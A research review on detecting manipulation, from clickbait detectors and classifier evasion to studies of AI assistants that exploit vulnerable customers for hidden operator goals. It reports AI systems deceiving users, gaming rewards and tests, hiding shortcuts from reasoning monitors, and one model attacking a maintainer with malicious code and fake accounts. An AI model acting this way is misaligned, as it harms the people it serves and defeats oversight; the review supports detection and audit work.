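The obvious response to a new trick is to collect examples and retrain the detector. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, call this the "industry approach" when a company also keeps its rules secret. In their simulations, it sometimes took many rounds to settle and sometimes never did. In the worked example, a publisher whose cosmetic rewrite stopped working would switch to the next best disguise, and keep switching until every remaining disguise earned fewer than 6,000 clicks. Each round also needs new labels. If the labellers treat every toned-down headline as disguised clickbait, the retrained detector will penalise publishers who have actually improved.

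Drift monitoring is supposed to show when retraining is due. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on classifiers that screen prompts to AI models. The monitor compares the latest scores with an earlier set and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 20% of the earlier scores and 60% of the latest ones are above 0.5, the gap is at least 0.4. The monitor correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated runs. When it compared 100 scores at a time, the alarm came after an average of about 40 prompts. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

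The simulated changes were fairly easy to notice because the prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful. Successful gaming could change the scores much less. Suppose 10% of posts score as clickbait, and their publishers reword them until they score as harmless. The largest gap between the cumulative score distributions before and after the rewording is then only about 0.1, while a standard test on two sets of 100 scores needs a gap of about 0.19 to show a change with confidence. A platform with millions of posts could compare larger sets and would notice the fall in clickbait scores, but the scores would fall in the same way if publishers had become more honest. To tell which had happened, someone would have to read a random sample of the posts that the detector had passed.

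Leong also tried a method that automatically adjusts the detector's decisions after an alarm. Its key step failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Simplifying the data helped, but Leong confirmed this for only one of the five kinds of change.

A second detector can catch some deliberate evasion. In another of Leong's tests, attackers altered 49 harmful prompts so that the main classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which they had not targeted, flagged 37 of them. When an attacker took both classifiers into account, 11 of 20 attempts got past both. For clickbait, disagreement between detectors would probably be a poor sign of evasion, since the four detectors that Molina and colleagues compared often disagreed about ordinary headlines.

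### Secrecy

A platform can make adaptation harder by not revealing how its detector works. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rules from the results. Companies also reveal a good deal themselves, and Nieman Lab could cite two of the phrases that Facebook's clickbait filters looked for.

Secrecy can even make a detector less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as:

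price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess about the rule − error when they respond to the actual rule

Hiding the classifier's rule can increase errors because a detector built to withstand gaming depends on predicting how creators will respond. If creators have to guess the rule, the platform has to predict what they will guess. Even when their guesses are close, many errors can follow, because creators change their content only as much as they think they need to and so cluster near the borderline. A slight misjudgment then puts many of them on the wrong side, including some who deserved to pass. Hiding the rule can also reduce errors, so this is not a general argument for publishing everything.

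Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan-request data suggest that secrecy particularly harms people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. Small publishers could be at a similar disadvantage. That would fit Chiou and Tucker's finding that more internet-savvy sites recovered first, though skill at search optimisation is only a rough proxy for knowing how Facebook's algorithm works.

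### Features that are costly to fake

A detector can give less weight to features that are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. The team first paid people to change particular habits, to measure how hard each was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. They then offered rewards to people whose phone use made the app classify them as, for example, high earners. When people learned how the app decided, standard models lost an average of 23% of their performance. Models that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake lost about 8%.

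Professional publishers have more to gain than the participants did and more time to experiment, so a content detector might lose more. The principle still seems sound. A phrase like "You won't believe" is easy to remove, but withholding the key fact earns the extra clicks, so a publisher who stops doing it loses them. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about spammers, who can easily reword a message but defeat its purpose if they remove the link to malware. On real data about spam reviews, their classifier, which accounts for how hard each feature is to change, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of that difficulty were rough.

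Finding the best classifier is difficult even in theory. Hardt and colleagues proved that when creators' costs of changing their content can take any form, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a classifier that is only better than all similar ones. A more basic difficulty is that platforms usually don't know what each change would cost a creator.

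Platforms also have to anticipate how publishers will try to fool a detector. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) shows that if people can score higher by moving effort from the desired activity to an undesired one, no decision rule will get them to do what the evaluator wants. A detector that compares headlines with articles could run into this problem. Instead of writing an honest headline, a publisher could add a paragraph to the article that repeats the headline's promise without fulfilling it. To prevent this, the platform has to know which features make a headline honest and which only tend to accompany honesty. Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out such causal relationships.

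Making tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people consume, according to a model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024). Creators in the model compete for recommendations on a platform that ranks content by engagement. They can invest in quality, which users like, or in tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement but annoy users. One explanation for the result is that users put up with tricks only if the content is good enough, so creators who use fewer tricks can keep their audience with lower quality. Users might still be better off, because they would face fewer tricks. The modeled platform also differs from one that directly demotes clickbait. But a fall in clickbait doesn't guarantee better articles, so a platform that wants them should measure quality separately.

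## Detecting manipulation by AI models from the conversation

An AI model can write a new reply for every customer, so its wording can vary far more than a publisher's headline can. The party that stands to gain from manipulation is often the *operator*, the business that deploys the assistant and writes its hidden instructions. Customers see only the replies, and an outside auditor, such as a consumer protection agency reading complaints, usually has only the conversation.

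Most research has used benchmarks to measure how often models manipulate people when given the opportunity. These benchmarks need a judge to decide which replies are manipulative, so they also provide evidence about detectors.

### Benchmarks for manipulative replies

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 models and looked for six kinds of dark pattern in the replies:

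- brand bias, which favours the developer's own products
- user retention, which fosters a sense of friendship with the user
- sycophancy, which bends the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs
- anthropomorphisation, which suggests that the chatbot is a person
- harmful generation, such as advice for committing crimes
- sneaking, which changes the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased or summarised

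Three language models judged the replies. On average, they found the pattern each prompt invited in 48% of conversations, with rates ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. The developers have since replaced all 14 models, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. Because the prompts invited the patterns, the rates also don't estimate everyday behaviour. For example, one user describes a rough day and says they could really use a friend, so a warm reply could easily count as user retention.

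Three people labelled 1,680 of the examples to check the judges. Each judge's overall kappa with them was between 0.70 and 0.75, but harmful generation, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.98, raised this figure. It is much easier to judge whether a model has written an essay in favour of starvation diets than whether it has manipulated anyone. Labels for sneaking, the most common pattern, were among the least reliable, with kappas of only 0.42 to 0.56. For sycophancy, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 depending on the judge.

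Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The models' replies can't show that the favouritism is deliberate. A model might praise its maker because someone trained it to, or because its training data contained a lot of the company's marketing.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise harmful replies, not how often they write them. Each of its 401 examples contains a request, a harmful reply and a safe one. Experts sorted the examples into seven kinds of harm, and their agreement on a sample was moderately high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68. Six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 84% accuracy on physical harm, their best category, and 71% on harm to autonomy, their worst category and the one closest to manipulation. But the models classified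 only the harmful replies, so the test doesn't show how many safe ones they would have flagged.

The newest of the three benchmarks, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses longer conversations. It tests 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring 15 strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was one of the most capable models tested.

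The instructions to both the assistant and the judge encouraged high manipulation scores. The assistant's instructions included a "hidden KPI" (a performance target) and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge's instructions allowed even one extra empathetic sentence to count as manipulation and discouraged giving a zero lightly. The judge also read the assistant's private reasoning, which a customer would not see, so its scores are weak evidence about whether manipulation can be detected from the conversation alone.

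Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues, with two people scoring each dialogue. After adjusting for how generously each person scored, Yue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.459 between the human scores and the judge's. They call this strong evidence of consistency. The correlation is certainly not due to chance, but the judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores.

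In a further test, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for making users dependent fell, but its scores for four other strategies rose, including hiding an aim behind apparent neutrality. They suggest that the model had adopted a more cautious style. If so, the judge was scoring a neutral tone as a sign of a hidden aim, which is a serious weakness because honest advisers also try to sound neutral.

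Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, studied a more concrete target, product recommendations by chatbots. They generated 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one without being asked, or recommended nothing. GPT-4 distinguished the three types with 65% accuracy from definitions alone and 86% after seeing one example of each. A small trained model reached 79%. A reader can check these labels by looking for the user's request, but an unrequested recommendation may still be sincere, so the label alone doesn't show that the recommendation serves an operator's goal.

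### Giving an assistant a goal it would not choose

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote either, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, the assistant strongly suggested it, "considering how tight things are right now".

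The researchers wrote 540 scenarios like this one, covering 12 areas of life from travel to health. They tested 15 models from the Mistral, OLMo, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families as follows:

1. They asked the model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, with no operator goal. They kept a scenario only if at least 12 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80% of those agreed.
2. They made the other option the operator's goal and wrote it into the assistant's hidden instructions.
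3. They wrote customer messages in matched pairs that differed by one sentence. In one message, for example, the customer says that money is extremely tight, and in the other that money is not an issue.
4. They collected the replies and had two other language models label them.

The first step shows which option the model recommends without instructions to promote either, so a later shift towards the other option must come from the instructions. Without that baseline, the model might have recommended the promoted option anyway, just as a shop assistant who recommends the expensive kettle may simply think it is better.

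The customers disclosed one of four vulnerabilities: distress, money worries, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to talk to. The operator's instructions came in five versions:

| Version | What the instructions said about the goal |
|---|---|
| No goal | Nothing |
| Overt | Get the customer to choose the option |
| Hidden | The same, but conceal the objective and write like a neutral, balanced adviser |
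| Policy | The same as overt, adding that management and the legal team have approved the objective |
| Incentive | The same as overt, with 100 points for success and an instruction to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears |

The customer never sees the goal in any version. "Overt" means only that nobody told the assistant to conceal it.

Each model gave two replies for every combination, or 80 replies per scenario. The models had a clear enough preference in 7,745 of the 8,100 model-scenario pairs, which gives 619,600 replies.

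A reply *pushes* if it steers the customer towards the operator's goal. It *exploits* if at least one sentence uses the situation the customer disclosed as a reason to take the option the operator favours, to decide now or to stop asking other people. Expressing sympathy or explaining costs is not enough. For example, "since money is tight, take the voucher" is an *exploitative push*, but "the voucher never expires" is ordinary sales talk.

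The labelling models agreed well on pushing (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85) but less well on exploitation (0.60). Two people who labelled 300 replies also agreed more on pushing (kappa of 0.90) than on exploitation (0.69). Where the two people agreed, the models' shared label for exploitation matched theirs with a high kappa of 0.89, but this figure leaves out the cases that people found hardest.

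### Measuring who the assistant targets

An assistant with a sales goal might seize on anything a customer mentions, including good news. To find out whether it targets vulnerable customers in particular, Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences:

τ = (e(goal, vulnerable) − e(no goal, vulnerable)) − (e(goal, control) − e(no goal, control))

Here e is the share of replies that exploit the disclosed situation. Suppose the goal raises this share from 4% to 24% for customers who say that money is tight, and from 3% to 13% for customers who say it is not an issue. Then:

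τ = (24 − 4) − (13 − 3) = 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points

The first subtraction removes the exploitation that happens without any goal. The second removes the general increase that comes from having something to sell. The remaining 10 points are the extra exploitation of customers with money worries.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 of them targeted customers who disclosed distress or money worries. Among the nine open-source models, an overt goal raised the share of replies pushing it from 14% to 54%, and the incentive raised the share to 69%. The overt goal had a targeting effect of 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries, but none for people with nobody to talk to. People with little knowledge faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed to know the subject, perhaps because flattery can easily dissuade a confident customer from checking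 further.

Newer models varied in their behavior. Gemini 3.6 Flash had targeting effects of about 20 points for both distress and money worries. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies under the overt goal but exploited money worries less than the controls. In one reply, it told a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had instructions to sell.

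Some of the goals are not very realistic. An airline may well want its assistant to promote vouchers, but few businesses would want a customer to sleep off a head injury at home, as Gemini 3.6 Flash advised one anxious customer to do. However, targeting also appeared with ordinary upselling. When the goal favored a more expensive or faster option, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points in the open-source models, and money worries raised it by 5.7 points.

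### Three tasks for a detector

The researchers knew each assistant's instructions, but an auditor would not. They therefore trained detectors for three separate tasks:

- *Screening* finds exploitative pushes among all replies.
- *Exploitation detection* starts with replies that push an option and separates those that exploit the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk.
- *Attribution* also starts with replies that push an option, and decides whether an operator's goal was behind them. Models sometimes push the same option without any goal.

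The first two tasks concern the form of the reply. Attribution concerns its cause, which is closer to intent, but only a limited kind of intent. The assistant's overt instructions were to get the customer to choose an option, and they did not mention the customer's troubles. Perfect attribution would show that the airline wanted to promote vouchers, but not that it wanted anyone to use a customer's poverty to do it.

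The detectors were trained on replies from the nine open-source models under the no-goal and overt instructions. An auditor could produce the same kind of data without any company's cooperation. The tests covered new scenarios, all four kinds of goal and the six closed-source models. Half the examples for each combination of scenario, model and customer message were positive, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the scenario. A detector given only the customer's message scored exactly 50%.

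The table shows average results for exploitation detection.

| Detector | What it read | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words and word pairs | Reply | 64% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Reply | 79% | 87% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Customer's message and reply | 83% | 91% |
| Three small LLM judges | Message and reply | 52–53% | 54–55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash as judges | Message and reply | 62% | 64–67% |

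The poor result for word counts suggests that exploitation is more than a set of stock phrases. The fine-tuned detectors lost only 1.3 points of AUROC when another model paraphrased the replies, and 3.2 points when that model also had to avoid giveaways such as "since you" and "given your". However, the paraphrasing model did not search for wording that would fool the detectors.

Reading the customer's message helps because a reply may be exploitative only in response to a particular disclosure. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the disclosure with its opposite and labelling each message and reply again. They kept only the replies whose label changed, so a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance. A detector that read both the message and the reply was 96% accurate. Most of the altered conversations sounded unnatural, but accuracy was still 94% on the ones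 that sounded natural.

The comparison with LLM judges is less conclusive. The judges were small or lightweight models and were given no examples, whereas Deol and colleagues found that three examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points on a related task. The fine-tuned detectors also had the advantage of training on labels from the same two models that labelled the test, so they could learn those models' labelling patterns. Those two were also language models, but they were given the operator's goal and examined each reply sentence by sentence. A stronger judge with better instructions might close much of the gap.

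Even the best detector missed more exploitative pushes when they were aimed at customers with money worries, where mistakes mattered most. On the open-source models' replies, it missed 29% of the pushes aimed at these customers, compared with 10% for customers who said money was not an issue. For the closed-source models, the figures were 30% and 3%. This is possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's problem, and either could start with "I know money is tight."

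### Precision when exploitation is uncommon

An auditor would start with all of an assistant's replies, most of them harmless. To simulate this, Jiang and colleagues ran the screening detectors on all of the open-source models' replies under the no-goal and overt instructions. Exploitative pushes made up 9.1% of these replies. Detectors that read both the message and the reply had an area under the precision-recall curve of 67% to 69%. This measure is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing would score 9.1%.

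At a threshold that balanced precision and recall, the better of the two had 65% precision and 67% recall, so about a third of its flags were wrong and it missed about a third of the exploitative pushes. Its AUROC of 94% alone would have made it look much more dependable.

Half the replies in this test came from assistants with an operator goal, but the share on real websites could be much lower. Based on its precision and recall, the detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

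That might be good enough for a regulator choosing which assistants to investigate, because exploitative replies would accumulate if an assistant produced them regularly. It would be a bigger problem for a browser extension that warned customers during a chat. Smith and colleagues found that warnings can protect people, but worried that poorly calibrated ones would make people distrust AI advice in general.

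### Unfamiliar models and unfamiliar troubles

The exploitation detectors worked well on models absent from their training data. On the closed-source models, their AUROC was at least 90% under every kind of goal. In a separate test, leaving one open-source family out of the training data lowered performance by only 1.4 points compared with a detector trained on the same amount of data. Leaving out one of the 12 areas of life lowered it by 0.2 points.

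Detectors performed worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on. When the team trained them on three of the four disclosed situations and tested them on the fourth, AUROC fell from 84% to 73%. This may be because models used different tactics for different vulnerabilities, so detectors trained on some tactics were less able to recognise others. The models mostly offered anxious customers relief, told customers with money worries that the expense was really a saving, and encouraged lonely customers to rely on the assistant.

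This matters because real customers have many troubles beyond the four tested, such as a bereavement, a difficult pregnancy or an immigration deadline. They would also describe them in their own words, whereas the study's customers mostly used fixed sentences. The detectors did 6.2 points worse on new phrasings of the same four situations.

The conversations were also simpler than real ones, each consisting of one English message and one reply about two options. A real assistant could learn about a customer's debts in one message and exploit them five messages later, without mentioning money again. The operator's goal always contradicted the model's own recommendation, so the study can't show how detectors would perform when the two match. It also didn't measure whether customers would have followed the advice.

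### When the operator hides the goal

Concealing the goal affected exploitation detection and attribution very differently. The table gives the AUROC of detectors trained on the open-source models with an overt goal.

| Test replies | Exploitation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, overt goal | 89% | 95% |
| Same models, incentive | 89% | 98% |
| Same models, hidden goal | 89% | 61% |
| Unseen closed-source models, overt goal | 92% | 94% |
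| Unseen closed-source models, hidden goal | 90% | 53% |
| Same models, goal hidden behind a caring friend's tone | 87% | 88% |
| Same models, goal hidden behind plain facts | 91% | 48% |

Exploitation remained detectable because the assistant had to use the customer's situation in its reply. In one conversation with a hidden goal, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a customer on a tight budget what looked like a balanced breakdown of the cost of laser treatment. It then mentioned a payment plan that would let them lock in the $3,000 package that day. The detector can identify this as a response to the customer's money worries without being given the assistant's reason for mentioning the plan.

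The instructions removed the signs that attribution had relied on, such as an enthusiastic sales tone. Without those signs, a push made for the operator looked much like one the model might have made on its own.

Jiang and colleagues' two human annotators also had trouble with hidden goals, correctly judging 56% and 66% of 50 pushes from the hidden-goal test. A detector trained on overt goals scored 58% on the same pushes. With only 50 pushes, 56% and 58% could easily be luck, though the second annotator may have noticed something useful. On 50 pushes from the overt test, the annotators scored 64% and 80%, and the detector scored 88%. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, acting as judges on a larger set, did slightly worse than guessing on hidden goals, with AUROCs of 44% and 47%.

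Advertising is easier to detect under similar conditions. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find advertisements that language models had blended into search answers, then had newer models write subtler ones. A small detector that read pairs of sentences found 94% of the original advertisements but only 63% of the subtle ones that gave rational reasons to buy. The best detector, which labelled individual words as belonging to a product, an advertiser or the rest of an advertisement, still found 99%. It wrongly flagged only about 10 of 4,316 answers without advertisements.

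The difference is probably that even a subtle advertisement had to name the product. In the airline conversation, the customer has already mentioned the voucher and the refund, so the assistant reveals nothing by naming either. An operator could also want to discourage complaints or keep people from cancelling, which would not require naming a product.

However, hidden goals do leave some traces in replies, and the original detectors had learned the wrong signs. When Jiang and colleagues trained an attribution detector on replies with hidden goals, its AUROC on new replies of the same kind was 95%. Training on a mixture of all four kinds of goal raised attribution on the closed-source models' hidden-goal replies from 53% to 84% and lowered it by less than 2 points on the others.

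The mixture worked because it included examples of hidden goals. On the open-source models, a mixture of only the overt, policy and incentive versions left attribution of hidden goals at 60%. Adding examples of two other ways of hiding a goal, the caring friend and the plain facts, raised it to 82%. An operator who invents a new way of hiding a goal would therefore still have an advantage, at least until someone collected examples of it.

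It is also uncertain whether these detectors recognise the hidden goal or the neutral tone used to hide it. The assistants with a hidden goal were told to write like a neutral adviser, but those without one were given no such instructions. A detector could therefore separate their replies by learning how models write when told to sound neutral, and might then flag an honest bank's assistant that had been told to be balanced. This is a real concern because a detector trained on the plain-facts style recognised new examples of it almost perfectly (99.6%) but was close to guessing on the caring-friend style (53%). Testing assistants told to sound neutral but given no goal would help settle the question.

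Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up instead of inferring them from an assistant's wording. Dishonest operators would have a reason to leave some goals out. Even an honest entry from an airline, such as "promote travel vouchers", would not show whether the airline knew its assistant was using customers' money worries to promote them.

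## What access to the AI model adds

A register of commercial goals is only as reliable as the operators who fill it in, but someone with access to the assistant can read its actual instructions. They may also be able to rerun it with one sentence changed, look up what its developer rewarded in training, and measure its internal activity as it writes. This access can provide evidence of intent that isn't available for human designers. For example, nobody can repeat a marketing meeting without the sales target to see whether the team still decides to add a countdown timer. However, customers have none of this access, and outside auditors usually have little.

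### Reading the instructions

An assistant's instructions are like a design document that the assistant actually uses. If an airline tells its assistant to promote vouchers and hide that goal, the airline almost certainly wants to promote vouchers covertly.

The instructions are weaker evidence of what the assistant will do. In Jiang and colleagues' controlled comparison, most models used customers' money worries to push the operator's goal without being told to, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed it. An operator who wanted deniability could write "increase voucher uptake" and leave the methods to the model.

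### Rerunning the model with one thing changed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that can be tested by rerunning the model. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. In general, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome *o* if another action *a′* would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to lead to *o* too.

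This definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he had been getting the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

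Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and wants, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. Let M be the situation, M*ₒ* the same situation with the outcome *o* already secured, and Γ the system's way of behaving in each. In simplified form, the system intends *o* if:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M*ₒ*)

The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes a difference, because an agent may act for several reasons at once. Someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax might still give if the tax saving alone were guaranteed whether or not they gave.

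Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still hinted if the user had mentioned an apple.

An auditor could test a sales assistant in the same way. Suppose the airline assistant with instructions to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund tells a customer who is short of money that the voucher "saves money". The auditor runs four versions of the conversation 100 times each, with these invented results:

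| What the assistant is told | Replies that push the voucher | Replies that claim it saves money |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 80 | 60 |
| The customer has already taken the voucher and can't change it | 4 | 3 |
| The customer already believes the voucher saves money but hasn't decided | 76 | 12 |
| The customer has already chosen a seat for another flight | 79 | 59 |

The assistant nearly always stops pushing once the customer has the voucher, which suggests that its aim was to get the customer to take the voucher. When the customer already believes that the voucher saves money, the assistant mostly drops that claim but keeps pushing, so it probably makes the claim to help the sale. Adding a sentence about the seat makes almost no difference, so the replies don't change just because the message contains an extra sentence.

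An adviser who mistakenly believed the voucher saved money could produce the same results. The auditor should therefore ask the assistant, without the sales instructions, which option leaves the customer with more money. If it reliably answers "the refund", an honest mistake becomes much less likely. The auditor could also make the voucher expire the next day. An assistant that still pushed it just as hard would show something like the indifference to people's reasons that Klenk describes.

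After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared a model's actions with its answers to direct questions. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that nobody would be harmed therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

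Changing what a model believes can also help distinguish motives. *Why do models task game* examines why models do what scores well instead of what the user wants. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points, which a crude habit would not explain.

The main weakness of reruns is that an added sentence may change more than the outcome of interest. In another of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned it, or that the mention made it give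 more weight to avoiding harm. In the voucher example, "the customer has already taken the voucher" might make the question seem settled, so the auditor should try several ways of securing each outcome.

The test can also find intent in very simple systems. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it seems to intend the warmth. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents. They prove that this definition matches the one based on beliefs and wants if the system makes the best choice under every possible change and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. It is unclear how closely language models meet these conditions. A positive result still helps predict what an assistant will do, even if philosophers disagree about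 whether it shows intent.

Rerunning a model doesn't always require access to its internal activity. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro using resampling, which repeats a task from a chosen point to see how each action changes the final outcome. An outside auditor could do the same with a commercial assistant, but would need the instructions the operator gave it to reproduce its behaviour reliably.

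### What the training rewarded

A developer's records show which behaviour earned a reward during training, but a reward for satisfying users can also teach a model to manipulate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

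- therapy-style conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs
- bookings that failed because of an error the user couldn't see
- requests for advice about trying something harmful for the first time
- political questions

The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the team then trained it to produce more replies like those the users gave a thumbs up and fewer like those they gave a thumbs down. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

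At first, harmful replies could win over all the users, which is unrealistic for therapy. The team therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable" in this way. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to target them while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others. It also did so when the notes didn't say the gameable users were gullible.

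Such targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. If the model manipulated every gameable user and nobody else, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 27%. Public tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

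Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tested four versions, including one given written principles, one that rated harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at detecting this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that remained.

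Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

These results come from simulated users and small, older models, so they don't show how often current assistants manipulate real people. Similar behaviour did appear, though, in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The study also shows why a reward is weak evidence of intent. The developer may have wanted only satisfied users, and the same thumbs up rewarded good advice to most users and harmful advice to a few. The training record is more useful for deciding where to look for manipulation, in this case among users who might approve of a harmful reply.

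A model may also not be aiming for what earned it a reward. Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained to collect the coin learned to run to the end instead, and kept running even when researchers put the coin in front of it. By the behavioural test, it never intended to get the coin. A chatbot trained on thumbs up might likewise keep flattering people out of habit, even when their approval is guaranteed.

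### What the model writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this text can give evidence of intent, as a company's internal emails can. Williams and colleagues gave one of their therapy models a private scratchpad and compared its reasoning about two versions of the same user, one gameable and one not. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice to the gameable user as good for that person. It often also showed that the model was willing to manipulate the user for their supposed benefit, which the reply didn't mention.

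Such a plan would be strong evidence of intent in an employee's notes, but earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues think training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a reward, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. A reader who took either kind of reasoning at face value would think the models better intentioned than their actions suggest.

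Penalising a model for what it writes can make its reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety card. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

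If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would therefore have come from the model discussing its shortcuts more briefly or in different words.

None of these shortcuts involved influencing a person, so the run is not direct evidence about manipulation. But it suggests what could happen if a developer penalised reasoning such as "this customer is anxious, so I'll mention the deadline". The model might stop writing that sentence but still mention the deadline, much as a publisher removes the phrases a clickbait filter looks for. Manipulation of this kind would be harder to notice than the shortcuts, because Google could look for those in the finished solutions, whereas people often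 disagree about whether a reply is manipulative.

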